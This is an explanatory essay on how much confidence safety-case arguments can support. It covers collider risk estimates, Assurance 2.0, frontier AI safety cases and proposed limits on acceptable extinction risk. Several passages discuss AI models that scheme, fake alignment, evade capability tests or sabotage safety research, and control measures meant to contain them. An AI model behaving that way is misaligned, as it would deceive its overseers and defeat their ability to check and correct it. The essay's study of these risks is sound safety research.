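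Ord and colleagues thought it optimistic to put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. They cited an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Scientists may rely on a wrong theory, apply a good theory through a wrong model, or make a calculation error. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model.

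Their main example is the fear that particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, might destroy the Earth. One proposed danger was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put this risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without any visible disaster.

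The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the claimed risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw that the experts had missed. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is not sufficient evidence that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion seems to have been right.

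Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster if it were unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low number, and that the latest safety report should not settle the question.

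At a conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the black-hole danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure makes sense only as P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, because nobody can be that sure an argument in physics contains no mistake.

Ord and colleagues are right about the formula, but 0.15% may be less bold than they suggest. A mistake in a safety argument removes a reason to think the collider is safe without adding a reason to think it is dangerous. How much the mistake should worry people depends on how plausible the disaster was to begin with. A flaw in the safety case for a chemical plant is more alarming, because chemical plants can explode in well-understood ways.

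They also answer the objection that an error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. When the reported risk is already close to zero, it has far more room to rise than to fall. Even if there were a 90% chance that their own reasoning was wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example would still rise to about one in 10 million.

### When a second line of argument helps

Ord and colleagues praised the 2008 analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings because it did not depend on a single argument. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, they either would grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still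 see.

If two arguments for the same claim are independent, both must fail before the claim loses all support, so their doubts multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use the example of showing that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. The combined doubt is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

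This gives 99.5% confidence, which neither method could easily provide alone. But if anything that would mislead the testers would also mislead the analysts, the second argument adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%.

When two arguments share an assumption, the total doubt usually falls between the figures for fully independent and fully dependent arguments. Suppose both rely on the same description of what the program should do, and this description has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the remaining doubts are still 5% and 10% and are independent, the total doubt is 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.05 × 0.10), or about 2.5%. That is five times the figure for fully independent arguments, and adding more arguments with the same assumption could never bring it below 2%.

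Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. Experiments showed some benefit, but much less than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

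For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each of two versions fails on 10% of those, and neither fails on any others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. In fact, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, which is 1 in 10,000.

Engineers cannot measure such overlap directly when the target is very small, because that would take as much testing as measuring the combined system. They can still put an upper limit on the chance that both parts fail if one part is simple enough that it might have no faults. If a complex system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and its simple backup has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000, because a backup with no faults does not fail even on hard inputs. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative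 reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, study how to reason cautiously when the assessor is unsure of both numbers.

Steps that must all be true have the opposite effect, since each one adds doubt. In an example with seven such steps, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each.

### Do the methods for calculating confidence work?

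A full safety case can contain thousands of claims and pieces of evidence, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the whole case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them in a 2016 NASA memorandum, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which they published as a journal article the next year.

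They placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method and found that hardly anyone had tried to meet it. Most of the papers offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. One team had tested its formulas on 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions.

Graydon and Holloway then repeated the worked examples with different inputs, and nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no example they could reproduce or adapt.

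In one case, they changed the evidence about one of a system's 21 hazards from good to very bad. The method's score for the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. With another method, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

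They thought nobody should use these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service without strong evidence that the results were trustworthy, though they did not conclude that probability theory was wrong. They also warned that people could trust a precise-looking number more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 with a new method for Assurance 2.0, their approach to building safety cases. Reviewers calculate confidence only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with specific objections to it. A case with one uncontrolled hazard would therefore fail before averaging could hide the problem. In the hazard list example, the method multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so reviewers who have almost no confidence in the list end up with almost no confidence in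 safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about relabelling hazards. Suppose we are 95% confident that engineers have controlled one of a system's two hazards and 50% confident about the other. A simple average gives 72.5%, but dividing the first hazard into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, but their own formula gives a better answer because it weights each hazard by its share of the total risk. If the ten parts split the original hazard's weight, the result remains 72.5%, though someone still has to estimate each hazard's share.

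The new method avoids the specific mistakes that Graydon and Holloway found. It does not answer their broader criticism, because Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and examples rather than trials. Graydon and Holloway had suggested checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents. Until someone runs these checks, the calculations are more useful for finding the weakest part of a safety case than for deciding whether to accept it.

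### Later conservative methods

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach of Bishop and colleagues, which asks experts for only a few beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. The paper applies this approach to claims that a new system is better than an older one, combining those claims with statistical evidence.

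Conservative methods can also allow for doubt about whether trials are independent. Ignoring that doubt can make an assessment far too optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still pass a long test if its failures come in clusters.

An assessor cannot use any of these methods to determine how large the residual doubt should be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and not only because of dishonesty or regulators who are too close to industry.

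Strigini suggested in his 2023 talk that researchers study the history of such claims to learn how much to doubt each kind. If 1 in 20 comparable safety cases turned out to be seriously wrong, a regulator could start with a residual doubt of 5% and ask the developer for reasons to go lower. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of past claims to count, but a new industry would have to explain why its arguments should fail less often than theirs.

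## Measuring confidence in frontier AI safety cases, from 2024

Frontier AI had no record of safety cases when Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published an early proposal for them in March 2024. They argued that developers could at first show that a model was unable to cause a catastrophe. As models grew more capable, developers would instead have to show that they could control the model, then that they could trust it, and finally that they could defer to the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. In October Marie Buhl and colleagues argued similarly for safety cases but admitted that there was "still little clarity" about what they would look like.

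The UK's AI Security Institute warned against expecting the safety case sketches of 2024 to be high-confidence. Methods for controlling very capable models depended on unsolved research problems, so sketch writers had to assume the results of experiments that nobody had run. Researchers also disagreed widely about whether capable models would try to get around safety measures.

At a conference that November, Bloomfield and Rushby said that red-teaming, random testing and similar checks gave only "very low confidence" in existing models. They suggested surrounding a model with simpler components that could check its behaviour, since people can justify much more confidence in something they understand.

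### A test case about cyberattacks

In February 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence one of these safety cases could support. They used a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues had published a few months earlier. Its top-level claim is that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The template supports this with the claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

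A developer can test whether a model helps with conventional attacks by giving it hacking tasks. It cannot test for a type of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on noticing such attacks after release and responding to them. In Barrett and colleagues' invented example, the developer claims that it can take the model offline within seven days of a novel attack, allowing one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to update the safety case, and one to switch the model off. A separate argument is that no novel attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. This would be reassuring only if attacks involving AI do damage no faster than earlier ones did.

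Barrett and colleagues assessed this argument with Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, in which the first step is to make the argument logically complete. For example, the three time limits add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. The safety case has to include this assumption as a "side-claim", with support for it. Likewise, a successful shutdown drill supports the claim about switching off the model only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

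Reviewers then weigh each piece of evidence by how much it changes their belief. One measure, named after Keynes, compares the probability of a claim C after seeing the evidence E with its probability before:

log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

If a reviewer was already 90% sure of a claim and a test raises this to 92%, the claim is probable but the test contributed little. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how large the increase must be. Barrett and colleagues suppose that this depends on the system and how much harm it could do.

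The next stage is a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. A defeater can be a reason to think that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence does not support the claim. In the example, one defeater is that hackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on detection within a day. Another is that executives under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol that their staff had rehearsed. Until someone answers a defeater or accepts it as a residual risk, every claim that depends on the doubtful step counts as unsupported, including the top-level one.

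A safety case's authors look for defeaters, and so do colleagues and outsiders whose job is to find fault. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which opposing lawyers correct each other's bias. When the safety case is finished, its authors must be confident that "no credible doubts remain" that could change the decision. This standard resembles the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt", and "credible" is no easier to define than "reasonable".

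The developer cannot resolve every doubt, so it must judge whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues found a serious difficulty with this judgment when monitoring might miss a novel attack. Someone has to estimate how likely a miss is and how much damage it would do, but the developer relied on monitoring because nobody could describe such attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into recovering from unforeseen harm, which would at least reduce the damage from anything left out of the estimate.

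### A panel of fifty language models

Assurance 2.0 attaches probabilities to the parts of an argument only after these checks. Some are easy to assign because the result is known, such as whether a test score fell below a limit. Others are forecasts, such as whether executives will switch off a profitable model within a day.

The Delphi method is an established way to get such forecasts. Experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and told them to answer in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or futurist. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

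The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The panel was better calibrated than the people on Metaculus, who could draw on more recent news.

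The result is encouraging but weaker support than it sounds. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen, but those answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, whereas a safety case depends on probabilities very close to 100%. The 50 experts were also one model given different instructions, so they could all make the same mistake.

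Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to be right. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave only 19% to the defeater that a model might scheme to get past the training meant to reveal what it can do. When the team ran the panel ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points. An outside reviewer could therefore reproduce the 67%, which is an advantage over a figure that one engineer made up. But reproducing the figure cannot show that it is correct, and these defeaters had no known outcomes to check it against.

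### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

The shutdown argument has seven parts that someone must put a probability on. Barrett and colleagues used the following figures to illustrate the calculation.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff update the safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% |
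| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% |

The seventh part is the side-claim that each step follows the last without delay, which they put at 80%. If the seven parts are independent, the probability that all of them are true is their product:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

Confidence in each part is at least 60%, but confidence in the whole argument is only 17%. Lawyers see the same effect in lawsuits that require proving several elements.

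Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, which instead adds up the doubt about each part (100% minus the confidence in it). The chance that at least one part is false cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts, so confidence in the whole is at least 100% minus that sum. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method guarantees no minimum confidence, and Barrett and colleagues record the result as zero.

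They then asked how good the parts would have to be for the whole argument to reach 95%. Suppose that all seven have the same probability p. Multiplication gives:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

Under the sum of doubts, the seven doubts may total no more than 5%:

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929

Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part. The results are close because the methods differ only in how they treat several parts failing together, which is rare when the doubt about each part is small.

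A complete safety case has far more than seven parts. By the same arithmetic, each part of a hundred-part case would need about 99.95% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. If the overall target were 99.9%, even the small shutdown argument would need about 99.99% for each part. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify such figures for forecasts about a new technology, and warned that 95% might be far too low for the most dangerous systems. They considered it still an open question whether any practical method can deliver the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

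These demanding figures follow partly from assumptions. The paper describes both methods as relying on independence, but only multiplication does. Adding up the doubts gives a valid minimum however the parts are related, which is why the result is so cautious. If seven parts are each 95% certain, confidence in the whole is at least 65%. It is about 70% if the parts are independent, and could be as high as 95% if they all hold or all fail together. Monitoring, updating and shutdown might depend on the same budget and staff, so the actual figure is probably between 70% and 95%.

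The calculation also assumes that the argument needs every part. That is true of a chain of steps, but a developer may be able to support a doubtful step with a second argument that relies on different evidence. The developer could also make the claim easier to support by including a probability, for example by claiming that the chance of a cyberattack costing more than a stated sum is below 1%.

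More troublingly, extra care can lower the score. Each new claim adds some doubt, so an author who spells out ten assumptions gets a lower score than one who leaves them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to adjust the figures upwards to reward a more detailed argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### The York critique

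Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have left out too many of the techniques engineers use in safety cases. Clymer's and Buhl's teams had justified safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The York team argues that this justification fails if AI developers use the name but not the techniques.

The York team's main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. The team also objects to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. It thinks a developer's organisation and safety culture matter more as models become more powerful and harder to understand, whereas some AI researchers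 had implied that they matter only in arguments about less capable models.

Their case study shows what they would like to see instead. Its top-level goal is to show that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They examine two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards.

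With weapons, for example, the danger begins with information in the training data, and developers cannot remove all of it because the dataset is so large. They can use people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests, but this works imperfectly, so they also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody in the company must then accept the remaining risk, including any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

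The case study makes it much easier to see which danger each safeguard is meant to address. However, it is only a sketch. It covers two of many hazards and draws its evidence from published research instead of one developer's records. It also does not calculate confidence, and the York team accepts that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be hard to apply to systems as uncertain as frontier AI.

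Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy had already proposed a wider structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Habli also co-wrote the critique. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated one connects technical claims with the people and institutions around the system, and a grounded one uses established safety practices such as hazard analysis.

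The full structure combines four arguments, which cover the ethics of using the system and the safety of the whole system, of any models trained for a specific purpose, and of any general-purpose model inside it. Habli and colleagues give the example of AI that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The developer can penalise the model during training for suggesting a drug that raises blood pressure when a patient's pressure is already high. Whether the penalty is right is partly a medical question, so engineers cannot answer it by measuring the model alone. Similarly, a general-purpose model that contains information about biological weapons becomes dangerous only when someone has the intention and materials to use that information.

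A safety case on this plan would contain many more claims than the cyber template, so multiplying their probabilities would give a lower number. It would still be the better case because it would leave out fewer ways for things to go wrong, and anyone who used the number to compare it with a narrower case would choose the worse one. However, a broader safety case may not make a system safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible.

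### A pass mark or a way to find the weakest step

A regulator could use a confidence figure as a pass mark, for example by refusing any safety case below 95%. A developer could use the same figure to decide which part of its argument to improve first. Errors that make the figure unreliable as a pass mark can still leave it useful for setting priorities. If the true probability of each part of the shutdown argument is only nine-tenths of the estimate, the true total is 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the calculated one, and a safety case that seemed to pass comfortably might actually fail. But the ranking of the parts doesn't change, so the developer would still work on the weakest one first.

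In Barrett and colleagues' example of how this could work, answering the doubt about undetected attacks would raise confidence in the shutdown argument from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about executives would raise it only to 20%. They also calculate a priority score for each defeater by adding this improvement to the probability that the defeater is right, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. The doubt about undetected attacks scores 1.38 and the one about executives 0.85.

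The score should be used with care. The improvements in confidence are so small compared with the other numbers that leaving them out would give 1.25 and 0.81, and the same order. A team could also change the order by changing the weights, so Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how much the weights matter. The score also can't cover doubts that nobody has written down.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their calculations to compare versions of an argument, not to reach a trustworthy absolute figure, and Barrett and colleagues came to agree. Working engineers may be more sceptical. In a study that the paper cites, researchers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

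Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also did not put a number on their confidence when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind had argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked them.

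The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios but described the strength of the evidence in words instead, and gave no point estimates in their main text. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and several tests overlapped, so multiplying their ratios would have counted some evidence more than once. More importantly, the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use, a difference that a single precise figure could have hidden.

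The reviewers did not assess confidence in the whole case because too many defeaters were unresolved. One was that severe harm may not require stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone trying to hide anything. The reviewers recommended that developers state their confidence in the top-level claim, or at least say which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers should judge which parts are weakest before reading the developer's view.

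*Defeater Cards* (2026) also concentrates on reasons for doubt. It offers a template for recording why someone raised a doubt, what it assumes and how much it could damage the argument. The record matters most when the safety case's authors dismiss a doubt, because a reviewer can then check their reasons. The paper warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create "an illusion of rigor". If nobody can quantify a new model's absolute safety, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* allows a developer to claim only that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one on relevant tests. This avoids a difficult estimate, but it doesn't establish that the new model is safe enough if the earlier one was not.

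Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask whether the person who approves a release understands the safety case. This has become more pressing now that AI can write convincing documents that nobody has thought through. Under their proposal, decision-makers would have to explain the argument in their own words, predict what would happen if a piece of evidence proved weak, and list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

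The team tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The company wanted losses from faults in the agent's code to stay below $10 million, but the team lacked evidence that the proposed safeguards would work and did not assess confidence. The exercise still changed the company's decision from approving the agent to investing in better controls and gathering more evidence. The team also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not have anyone take them, so it is too early to say whether they can distinguish real understanding from a fluent summary.

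To justify a pass mark, developers would need to show that claims they call 99% certain are true about 99% of the time. The Metaculus experiment measured this kind of accuracy, but for general news questions. Developers could score some parts of a safety case similarly, for example by running unannounced shutdown drills and comparing the results with their forecasts. A good enough record for the seven-part argument would take a long time to build, because by the rule of three, supporting a figure of 99.3% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 420 comparable claims in a row without a failure.

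## What level of risk and confidence to demand of frontier AI, from 2024

Even with an accurate confidence figure, someone has to decide how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable before deciding whether to release a model. Researchers have proposed limits for frontier AI that differ by factors of thousands. They disagree mostly about how much would be lost by delaying and which comparisons are fair.

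### When to release and when to wait

Kaplan's formula for verdicts also works for releases. Call the benefit of releasing a safe model B, the loss from a catastrophe L, and the probability of catastrophe p. Releasing the model is better than shelving it only if:

p < B / (B + L)

If L is a thousand times B, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

A court eventually has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has, but a developer can usually wait. Suppose that a delay costs c, and that the developer uses the time to lower the chance of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁. The delay then prevents an average loss of (p₀ − p₁) × L, so the developer should release now only if:

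(p₀ − p₁) × L < c

Strictly, B + L should replace L here, because a catastrophe also destroys the benefit of the release, but the correction hardly matters when L is much larger than B. Extra testing lowers the risk only if the developer would act on a bad result.

For example, suppose a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits in its first year, so a three-month delay costs $2.5 billion. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a catastrophe that kills a million people is a loss of $10 trillion, a thousand times the benefit. The developer puts the risk at 0.05%, half the limit, so releasing the model is better than shelving it. But if three months of work would cut the risk to 0.02%, the delay would reduce the expected loss by 0.0003 × $10 trillion,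 or $3 billion. That is more than the delay costs, so the developer should wait.

The answer depends enormously on the size of the catastrophe.

| Deaths | Loss | Highest acceptable risk | Cut in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 50% | 12.5 percentage points |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.025 percentage points |
| 8 billion | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 32 million |

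In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does a similar calculation in lives. If mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million people on average.

Few people would let a company take a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people for $10 billion, as the top row allows. The formula permits this because it adds up gains and losses as if they all went to one person. In practice, customers and shareholders would receive much of the benefit, while many of those killed would never have agreed to the risk.

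A company that counts only its own money will accept even more risk. Suppose the developer keeps $2 billion of the benefit, and a catastrophe would wipe out the company's entire value of $500 billion. Its limit is then 2/502, or about 0.4%, which is four times society's limit for a catastrophe that kills a million people. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its limit stays at 0.4% even if everyone would die, when it is about 32,000 times society's limit.

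### Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (23 January 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed what a safety case should establish for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. He was concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, such as AI taking control of the world. He suggested that a company might have to show that the total existential risk it posed over its lifetime was below 0.25%.

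Greenblatt called this figure a guess at how much risk most people's moral views would roughly allow a company to take, without outside pressure, instead of delaying to make its AI safer. If advanced AI would prevent deaths, more people would die during a delay. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries. He weighed the deaths from delay against the possible loss of human control over the future and the deaths from an AI catastrophe, which he thought would kill slightly less than half of humanity on average. He also considered the disruption AI would cause and the yearly risk of other disasters. He was sympathetic to a higher limit of 1%.

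The waiting rule suggests why 0.25% might be reasonable. If the remaining risk is 0.25% and a catastrophe would kill half of humanity, even a delay that removed all the risk would save only 0.125% of people on average. A year's delay could cause more deaths than that if AI would otherwise have prevented most early deaths. But this comparison assumes that AI would save those lives quickly, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Someone who doubts that assumption or cares about those future people should want a lower limit.

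A separate limit for each company would let the total risk grow with the number of companies. If ten companies each used their full 0.25% and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 2.5%. Greenblatt therefore preferred a budget of roughly 0.25% for the whole industry for all time, which companies could trade like pollution permits. A company acting alone could estimate its share of the industry and take the same share of the budget. A company with a fifth of the industry would get 0.05%, and if it expected to release ten equally risky models, each safety case would have to show a risk below 0.005%.

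Greenblatt's 0.25% is the risk as well-regarded AI safety researchers would judge it, so it already includes their doubts about the safety case. If a flaw in the argument would mean a 10% risk of catastrophe, they could give such a flaw at most a 2.5% chance and stay within 0.25%, even if a sound argument would show no risk.

### From 3% to 0.25%

Greenblatt thought there was a less than 20% chance that companies would make such safety cases if they built this kind of AI within four years. They would have to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, and he thought no company was likely to manage that in time. They would also have to deal with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

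He considered scheming fairly likely before seeing any evidence, and he doubted that existing tests could rule it out. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked reassuring, he could imagine lowering his estimate to about 3%. He gave this only about a 15% chance of happening. The company would then need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of safety. In odds, 3% is 3 to 97, and dividing by 13 gives:

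(3/97) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24%

The company could look for evidence that the model is not scheming, or it could argue for "control", meaning that its safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model were scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not use control to cut the risk tenfold and still remain competitive. He put that chance at 25% even for a fourfold cut, which would leave a risk of about 0.8%, three times his limit.

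Earlier AI systems might speed up the research. Greenblatt estimated that they could add the equivalent of six years' work, on assumptions he considered optimistic. But most of that work would come from AI already powerful enough to need its own safety case, since it could sabotage the research if it were scheming.

An expert who spent a long time with all the evidence might become convinced that a model was safe without being able to convince others, but a safety case has to set out the argument so that other people can check it. Greenblatt adds that a developer may have an 80% chance of building a safe model without ever being able to tell whether it has succeeded. It is much harder to have an 80% chance of being nearly certain that the model is safe.

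He did not expect companies to stop if they failed to meet the standard. Finishing a high-assurance safety case could take many years, and a company that paused that long would fall too far behind to catch up. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% existential risk every year, though some might pause if they thought the risk was above 50%. Raising the limit from 0.25% to 5% would make safety cases easier to write but would not change companies' behaviour much.

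More controversially, Greenblatt often would not want a relatively responsible company to pause, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from less careful rivals, even if it could not prove those models safe. This may be true of some company at some point, but the leaders of every company can tell themselves that theirs is the responsible one, and Greenblatt expected them to.

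Since development would probably continue either way, he preferred research that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety methods work best. A test that a company would cite if the model passed but ignore if it failed does little to reduce the risk.

### What has changed since January 2025

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for cooperation between companies and between countries to "pace" the frontier, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Greenblatt had written that basically no AI company publicly showed much interest in coordinating with the others, which is no longer true. Cooperation would let a company pause without losing ground to its rivals, but a call for cooperation is much weaker than an agreement.

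Several experts have also become more worried, or at least more public about their worries. Greenblatt had said he expected to roughly share the estimates of Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, more than 40 times Greenblatt's limit.

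Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post received over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Such estimates are personal judgements and could easily be wrong. But Greenblatt tied his limit to the views of experts like Christiano, so a safety case would have to overcome their fears. His forecast covers AI built by January 2029, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

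### Russell's 1 in 100 million

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, wants a far stricter limit. On 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the testimony. Russell said people need confidence that the risk from AI is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, but he did not say how much confidence they need.

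In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

That comparison is loose, because executives' estimates of 10% or 25% cover an unstated period, while his limit is for a single year. A 10% risk is about a million times his limit of 1 in 100 million if it is spread over ten years, and ten million times if it all falls in one year.

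Greenblatt's 0.25%, spread evenly over 50 years, is a risk of 1 in 20,000 each year, or 5,000 times Russell's limit. Russell's limit allows an average of about 80 deaths a year, and Greenblatt's allows up to 200,000.

Russell's figure is not extreme by the standards of his own comparison, since extinction would be much more than 100 times worse than a meltdown. But asteroids bring no benefits, so a higher risk might be acceptable from a technology that cures diseases. The problem of residual doubt also applies to his limit, as it did to the tiny risk figures for particle colliders.

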